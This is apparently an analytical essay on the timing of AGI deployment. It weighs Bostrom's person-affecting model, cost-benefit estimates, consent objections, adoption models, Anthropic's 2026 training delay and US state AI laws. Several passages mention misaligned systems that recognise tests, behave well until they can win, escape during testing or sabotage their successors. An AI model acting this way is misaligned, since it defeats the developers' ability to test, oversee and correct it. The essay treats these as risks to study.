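According to the argument for caution, people now alive bear the risk of a misaligned AGI. How much risk they bear depends on when the harm comes and how long they would otherwise live. For example, a person with a constant 1 in 40 chance each year of dying from other causes has an average of 40 years left to live. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next five years, the chance that it kills this person is about 9.4 per cent. If the same 10 per cent is spread evenly over a century, the chance falls to about 3.7 per cent.

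For a total risk P spread evenly over T years, and a yearly mortality m from other causes, the chance is

P × (1 − e^(−mT)) ÷ (mT).

| Average remaining life | Risk spread over 5 years | Risk spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| 40 years | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| 70 years | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| 1,400 years | 10.0% | 9.7% |

The two columns differ only because some people die of something else before the catastrophe. Someone with ten years left will probably not live to see a disaster that could happen at any time in the next 100 years, but a child may well. The last row assumes that AI has also cut ordinary mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year. At that rate, about 93 per cent of people would still be alive after 100 years without a catastrophe, so hardly anyone would die before it happened, and the two columns are nearly equal.

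Late harm would fall mainly on later generations only if people keep ageing and dying as they do now. If a misaligned AGI cured ageing and then struck eighty years later, it would kill nearly everyone alive today, though they would have had eighty healthy years first. The prospect of a cure for ageing also gives people alive today a large stake in AI going well.

### Caution without concern for distant generations

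Many arguments for preventing human extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments cannot base policy on this. Many citizens reject the premise, and it also proves too much. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme costs on its present citizens for a tiny reduction in risk, and it would soon lose their support. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind American agencies use for road safety, already justifies much more spending on catastrophes. Their calculation goes as follows:

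1. Ord estimates the risk over the next 100 years at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant.
2. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. An average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
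3. A package of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They judge that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

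About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. The benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction is the least well-supported number here because it is a judgement. On these figures, the package's benefits to living Americans would cover its cost only if it cut the risk by about 0.08 points or more. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate, and their other assumptions are deliberately conservative. But most of the money would go towards pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The result therefore supports spending on preventing catastrophes in general more than any particular AI policy.

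The calculation also depends on timing. If the risk is constant from decade to decade, the average American's risk from AI is about 0.6 per cent over the next ten years. If all of Ord's 10 per cent fell within those ten years, it would be about 5.6 per cent. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, in which case the near-term risk would be lower than their figure.

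Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

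In his main example, AI poses a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to a year's output would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The yearly figure rises to 16.9 per cent if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2 per cent if it is twenty years away, because people can then spread the effort over more years.

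Nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it, and at least 1 per cent in about two thirds. Gilson (2026) reports that 1 per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

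That conclusion seems fairly safe, but it concerns money, not delay. Jones assumes that AI will arrive. In earlier work, he asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits, and was surprised to find that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom develops this thought in much more detail. He takes a person-affecting view, so like Jones he leaves future generations out of the calculation, but he argues for launching superintelligence fairly early.

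His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year, so they live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is x, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which beats 40 years whenever

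x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

So a launch with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone would still raise average life expectancy. This result depends almost entirely on the size of the reward, which is 35 ordinary lives. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The threshold also depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as highly as next year. Some people care less about the distant future, even apart from the chance that they won't live to see it. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3 per cent a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18.

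People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. In his middle setting for this kind of risk aversion, the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power of 0.74, so a life twice as long is only about 1.67 times as valuable. But life after AGI might be better as well as longer, which would make the extra years more valuable.

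Applying Bostrom's formulas with these settings gives very different thresholds.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, with every year counting equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life after AGI twice as good | 72% |
| The same again, with risk aversion | 61% |

All of these figures are high compared with the risks most people would accept from a new technology. But one modest change in how much people care about the remote future lowers the figure from 97 to 44 per cent, so the 97 per cent figure, the most striking in the paper, is one of the least robust.

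### How long to wait

Never launching is a poor alternative for comparison if people could launch later and more safely. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk of a launch falls at a steady rate as safety research advances, and asks which launch date gives the longest expected life. Counting every year of life equally, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

The symbols have the following meanings:

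- t* is the best delay, in years.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is yearly mortality before AGI, 1/40.
- m₁ is yearly mortality after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- r is the rate of safety progress. It has nothing to do with the *r* that measures returns to AI research effort. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

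If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about 9.4 years when the initial risk is 50 per cent, and about 8 months when it is 20 per cent. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. At that point, waiting another year would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but each person would also have about a 2 per cent chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well, so further delay would bring no net benefit.

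The 97 per cent threshold can therefore be misleading. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, people could expect 700 more years if they launched now, 40 if they never launched, and about 910 if they waited 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the date hardly matters, because the best delay adds less than a year to an expected 1,120.

The next table gives the best delay for other rates of safety progress.

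| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are unnecessary if alignment research progresses very fast and often pointless if it progresses very slowly, as the 50 per cent column shows. Someone pessimistic about that research might therefore favour launching at once. This odd result comes from counting only the people who would die while waiting.

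Discounting usually lengthens the delay, because it reduces the benefits of AGI more than the loss of the next few years. At 3 per cent a year, a delay of 9.4 years becomes 11.3 years, and one of 8 months becomes 2.6 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, people have a reason to hurry, and the delays fall to 6.7 years and zero, respectively. Risk aversion lengthens them again somewhat.

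On Bostrom's assumptions, existing people should want a great deal of safety research, and should want it quickly. Suppose that more spending on it doubled the yearly fall in risk from 10 to 20 per cent. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, people would launch after 7.3 years, about two years sooner than otherwise, and at about half the risk. Their expected remaining life would rise from about 910 years to about 1,060.

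### A short pause once AGI exists

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have an AGI, they can study it under constraint and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very little afterwards.

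If so, a month of delay adds the most safety just after AGI becomes possible. For a wide range of settings, the best plan includes a pause of some months or a few years between having AGI and deploying it widely. In some of them, it is also better to reach AGI sooner, so that the period when delay helps most comes earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, similarly concludes from the paper that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

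The best length of the pause also depends on the other risks people face while they wait. Systems just short of AGI might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people to make biological weapons, and more people would then die during a long pause. A medical breakthrough would make waiting safer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years even without AGI, Bostrom thinks they might reasonably wait 50 years to launch, since most of them could expect to still be alive.

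In another version, developers test the system during the pause. Each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A very dangerous system will usually fail several times, so the developers learn that they should keep working. The tests are poor at separating a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they are still useful, and the best plan is a rule that bases the launch decision on their results instead of a fixed date. Unless the system starts out very risky, this rule usually leads to a launch within a year or two.

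This version works only if dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones, which might not hold for a misaligned system that recognised it was being tested. The rapid early progress is also an assumption, and progress would be much slower if the developer could not trust help from the system it was studying.

Bostrom acknowledges that an actual pause might go worse than the one in the model. It might come too early and make people unwilling to try again. It might exempt military projects or push work into secret ones. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its own lead, because it would end when a rival caught up. It would also be short, since he puts current leads at a few months.

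### The old, the sick and the young

An average remaining life of 40 years covers people with very different amounts of time left. With a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 4 months for someone with 10 years left and about 14 years for someone with 70. Delaying the launch long enough to suit a healthy teenager would let many old people die shortly before the cure arrived, while launching early enough to suit the old would expose the teenager to far more risk than necessary.

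Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and ill are also the least able to wait. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

This would reverse on the view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy. Further years would then add little, the young would have the stronger claim because they might never get that far, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people today are so often ill, lonely or in pain, which successful AGI would change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at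 most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's tenth century of life against another's normal lifespan. Young people would have to accept that trade if AGI were launched early.

### What a single launch leaves out

Bostrom's model has a single launch that succeeds or fails at once, but real systems might do harm years after people start using them. On its own, this delay makes little difference. With a 20 per cent risk, a launch today gives a life expectancy of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. If the same risk were spread over the ten years after launch, the people who died would live about five years longer on average. That would add 0.2 × 5 = 1 year, raising life expectancy to about 1,121 years.

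The ten years would matter much more if people used them to find and fix the problem. Preventing a quarter of those catastrophes would cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent and add 70 expected years, about seventy times as much as the postponement alone. Whether harm comes early or late therefore matters to people alive today mainly because it affects their chance to correct the problem.

Assuming a single launch also leaves out what happens after a success. Suppose that a first AGI turns out to be safe and brings mortality down to 1 in 1,400 a year. Its developer then wants to launch a more powerful successor with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. People could now expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40, so the launch would shorten their lives by 70 years on average. They also lose almost nothing by waiting. In the formula, m₀ has fallen to m₁, so the best delay is infinite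 as long as safety keeps improving.

So the reasoning that favours a fairly early first launch also favours great caution about the second. Bostrom makes a similar point about a world where people have almost stopped dying before AGI arrives. He adds that they might still want to launch AGI eventually, if it would make their lives much better and they cared less about the distant future. But a developer would be misusing the argument if it kept justifying each new model as a way to save dying people after few people were dying.

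### Consent, children and the survival of humanity

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts they would, and expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the model could answer that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism and thinks it is especially bad here because the people being overruled might all die.

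His guess about public opinion may be wrong, but the complaint does not depend on the exact number. A surgeon who is right about the odds still needs the patient's permission, so Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery makes the omission of consent more noticeable.

Many readers who commented on the paper pointed out that the model counts how long and how well existing people live, but not their wishes for their children to have good lives or, in many cases, for humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom briefly discusses families. He thinks their preferences may roughly cancel out, because old people who care about their grandchildren have a reason to prefer a later launch, and young people who care about their grandparents have a reason to prefer an earlier one. This is plausible for relatives, but the wish for humanity to survive wouldn't cancel out in the same way, because hardly anyone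 has the opposite wish.

In the discussion, Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his final position. He sees it as one part of a sensible morality, worth studying on its own, and most of his earlier work emphasised future generations instead. He also argued that governments already care far more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. One critic answered that governments do plan for the future, citing nuclear waste rules that plan for hundreds of years. Another reader agreed with Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and the world's slow response to climate change.

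This evidence suggests that people give future generations some weight, though less than they give themselves. Even a little weight changes the model's result. One commenter modified the model so that people would sacrifice 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would accept a delay of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would reduce the risk at launch to about 6 per cent instead of 18.6. This is probably the most damaging objection to using the model to guide policy, because it requires only the ordinary concern for later generations that most parents already have, not longtermist philosophy.

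Häggström suspects that the narrow focus works as a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the reckless policies his paper might encourage. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but a hurried reader could easily remember the surgery analogy and miss that qualification.

### Whether everyone would get 1,400 years

Because the model works with averages, it treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. One commenter argued that almost everybody would find accepting the certain deaths monstrous, and that accepting the risk to everyone is worse, since the certain deaths would at least leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model only shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally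 from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

Averages also don't show who benefits. If only half of humanity ever received the new medicine and everyone else lived another 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 720 years, and the threshold would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. But any risk at all would leave the half who received nothing worse off. Such unequal access is a real possibility, since people in poor countries already wait years for medicines that rich countries have.

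Several commenters pointed out that death is the worst outcome in the model, although a powerful AI, or the people who controlled it, could keep others alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, launching would be better than never launching only if the risk of failure were below about 49 per cent. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. That holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

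Finally, existing people might gain long lives without superintelligence. One critic complained that Bostrom estimates the effects of safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence, even though he admits that one could delay the best launch date considerably. Others suggested preserving the brains of people who die now, in case later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer, but he was not optimistic that it would help soon. Research on ageing has been slow, and hardly anyone signs up for preservation, though he thinks it already has at least a reasonable chance of working. If he is right about that chance, making preservation common before anyone has to decide about a launch could be a fairly inexpensive way to reduce what existing people lose by waiting.

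## What decisions about deployment can change

Bostrom's model calculates the launch date that would be best for people alive today. In practice, a company will probably choose the date. It will have rivals, it will know less about the risk than the model assumes, and it would bear only a small part of the harm if it chose badly.

### Why a developer might deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith's explanation combines mistakes about a system's safety with the profit motive, competition and harms that fall on other people, none of which requires a developer to be reckless.

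Mistakes matter more when several companies can build the same system, because the most optimistic company can deploy it even if the others wouldn't. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Real companies use similar tests and would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure but makes it more likely that several would deploy at once.

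A launch can be worthwhile for a company even when its expected harm to the world far exceeds the profit. For example, a launch might earn $20 billion but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, even if it is held liable for everything, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Liability therefore works better for accidents small enough that the company can pay for all the damage.

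A cautious developer may also launch because it trusts its rivals less than itself. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter imagines a developer that gives a fast launch an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 per cent chance in anyone else's. If somebody is going to launch anyway, this developer would expect a worse outcome from stopping alone. But its rival may think the same of itself, and then both hurry, even if both would prefer a slower race with a 90 per cent chance of going well whoever won.

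In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), hopes competition can improve safety through a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a safety practice, recruits and customers come to expect it, and other companies copy it. He concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that competitors then race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate.

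### Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thought the release might endanger. Häggström accepts that a useful AI model does more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody knows the probability of disaster.

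Häggström grants in his reply to Bostrom that a veto for everyone would amount to a ban, so he wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The American midterms of November 2026 were a small step towards this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the view that voters showed they were "unhappy about AI". That is far from agreeing to a particular level of risk, and people in other countries had no vote.

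Accepting a risk for one launch also differs from accepting it for every launch in a series. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), which would not take long at the 2026 pace.

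### Waiting for information before an irreversible step

Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do damage worth 1,000 if it is not, and there is a 5 per cent chance it is not. Launching now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Waiting a year for tests would reduce the benefits by a tenth.

- If the tests catch every dangerous system, waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5.
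- If they catch half, it is worth 60.5.
- If they teach nothing, it is worth 35.5, and launching at once is better.

All this assumes that the damage is permanent. If the developer could undo a bad launch quickly enough to limit the damage to 20, launching now would be worth 94, and even perfect tests would not justify delaying the launch by a year.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and they keep suffering damage in proportion to the technology's abilities. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

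A sector should switch once

gain from using the new technology now > μ × λ × η × loss.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss is the present value of being stuck with the harmful technology instead of returning to the old one. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Gradual adoption is therefore worthwhile because damage can be irreversible. The sectors where a disaster would do least harm should adopt first, and the others should follow as μ falls.

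In the main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot stop using it. The probability that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. The best plan spreads the technology to every sector over about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and over almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

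The more productive technology calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with its abilities. This example discounts future damage by 4 per cent a year. Permanent damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year is then equivalent to a loss of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71, today. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the equivalent loss is $500. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, but most of them lie so far in the future that a few years' delay loses only a small share.

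That sevenfold difference arises largely because 3.8 per cent is close to the discount rate. The model does not work if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it cannot describe an economy in which AI causes explosive growth. The result also reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, and faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner.

### Where the case for gradual adoption fails

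Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that one planner decides for the whole economy. Without a planner, companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore harm to others. A company that waits while its rivals go ahead gives up its own benefits without preventing the disaster.

Gradual adoption across the economy limits damage only if the damage stays where people use the system. The model assumes this by treating any sector that has not switched to AI as safe. That is reasonable for harms such as AI damaging education in the schools that use it, but a misaligned system that took over would also affect schools that had never used it.

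The third difficulty is that people in the model learn about the danger simply as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that some harms appear only in use, which can justify adopting faster. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

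Suppose full adoption brings benefits of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 3, and the technology has a 35 per cent chance of being harmful. On average, using it for one period does slightly more harm than good.

| Adoption in the first period | Total value if people can stop later | Total value if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Full | 0.60 | −0.10 |

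If people can stop using AGI, they should adopt it fully, because the expected loss is small and they will learn whether to continue. If they can't stop, a limited trial is still better than nothing, but full adoption is worse.

Gans has a good argument about faults such as ChatGPT's flattery, which users noticed within days. It does not extend to a misaligned system that behaves well until it can win, because a limited trial would not reveal the misalignment. Waiting would not reveal it either, unless researchers used the time to develop tests that the system could not recognise or to examine its internal workings.

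### Five decisions, from training to published weights

Deployment is usually a series of decisions, and each one leaves fewer ways to prevent harm than the one before.

Delaying a training run prevents more kinds of harm than any later decision, because a model that does not exist cannot escape during testing, sabotage its successor or be stolen. But the developer has to decide when it knows least, before there is anything to test. Delay also does nothing about existing models, which may already be capable enough to cause trouble.

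**Internal use.** The developer decides whether employees can use a new model and which systems it can reach. Keeping the model away from the training of its successors, the company's security systems and most of its computers would make the kind of sabotage described in "AI 2027" much harder. If disaster would come quickly, this may be the last decision that matters. It is also the one where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed, because the company can make it without any customer or regulator knowing. Restricting internal use puts a company at a continuing disadvantage to rivals that use their best models for research.

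**Limited access.** A developer can next offer the model to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. This mainly reduces misuse, because the developer knows who the customers are and can cut them off. It also exposes some faults that employees would miss, but a few hundred customers are much less likely than the general public to run into a rare fault. Limiting access cannot undo anything the model has already done inside the company.

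**General release** adds copies and accounts, and makes more people dependent on the system. It matters most to people who expect harm to come late, because this is when hospitals, banks and governments begin to rely on the system. The developer can still withdraw the model, but this becomes harder as customers build their work around it. Holding back one model does little to prevent society from depending on AI if similar products are available.

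Publishing an AI's weights comes closest, of all deployment decisions, to the irreversible step in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Information that arrives later is therefore less useful than it would be after other deployment decisions, which makes waiting more valuable. Theft can have the same effect at any time after training, so a company that means to keep its weights private needs good security before training begins.

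In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) recommend that a regulator first decide whether a new algorithm can go straight to the public or must undergo a trial. After a trial, the regulator would decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on risky systems would work less well because the regulator cannot see how dangerous developers believe their systems to be. For a misaligned AGI, the trial would have to begin before the developer used the system internally.

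### Anthropic's delay and how much time it buys

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced measures affecting several of these decisions. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model until the company could run more tests. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using the model for capabilities research.

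Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, using its own model, estimates that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities would be only two to three days at the median, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

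A 42-day delay can set research back by only two or three days because other work continues. Anthropic has not paused its smaller experiments, so the run that begins in January can use better methods than a run in November would have. Existing models also keep writing code and helping researchers. Much of the loss is the extra help the new model would have given during those six weeks. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, an invented figure, the loss would be 6 per cent of 42 days, or about 2.5 days.

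Amodei says the continuing research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The two estimates may be compatible, since he seems to mean the date of Anthropic's next model, while the AI Futures Project estimates when AI becomes dangerous, which may take several more models.

The 14-day wait sounds much smaller but might achieve more. It applies to every new frontier model, and it would matter most later, when AI does most of the research and each model is a much better researcher than the last. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates for waits that last throughout the takeoff:

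| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures measure time and don't capture improvements in safety. Even if dangerous AI arrived only three days later than it otherwise would, better protection of the weights could prevent an irreversible theft, and a hundred more people working on safety might find a serious flaw. But three days is far too little for governments to pass laws or for the rest of the world to prepare.

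Outsiders also have trouble telling how much a company loses by voluntarily delaying. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an insider would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors do not seem to have feared a large loss. In September, Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already argued that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself, noting that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's public share offering.

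### Which decisions the law reaches

American rules mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law.

| Rule | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
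| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's law explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. This could alert officials to a danger that no customer had seen. But rules that make a developer publish a framework, report incidents or undergo audits don't require it to get permission before training a model or using that model in the developer's own research.

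The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 also covers safety work inside companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, so a company could leave without legal penalty.

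Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and by letting the government block either step if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

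The state laws and the accord apply most directly to how a developer uses its own models and releases them. None of them sets a pace for AI development, so a company could comply with all of them and still train a much stronger model every few months.

### The case against delay

A less careful developer may overtake one that waits. Amodei made this argument in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), saying that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a company, or even a country, that delayed for several years would probably lose the lead.

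This is a good argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weak one against a delay shorter than the lead or one that binds everyone. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same small lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, so the United States should pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, it should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take and whether China would accept a deal.

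Delay could also weaken later warnings because, as Bostrom notes, pausing too early may make people unwilling to pause again. And if a company holds back its models but keeps training new ones, the public will see fewer of the intermediate systems whose faults might have alarmed them, and the eventual release will be a bigger step. This second problem is a reason to delay training rather than delay release. A developer can also reduce it by giving outside testers access to unreleased models and publishing what they find, though it is hard to make a test report as persuasive as an experience millions of people have had themselves.

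Finally, delay postpones the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in Bostrom's analysis the best delay is finite because about 170,000 people die every day. If we assume, very generously, that AGI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, about 425,000 people would die because of a delay of two and a half days. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.005 percentage points. If AGI really did arrive six weeks later, about 7 million people would die because of the delay, and the reduction would have to be more than about 0.09 points. If the risk is anywhere near 10 per cent, six weeks could plausibly achieve that, provided researchers did serious safety work and learned something from it.
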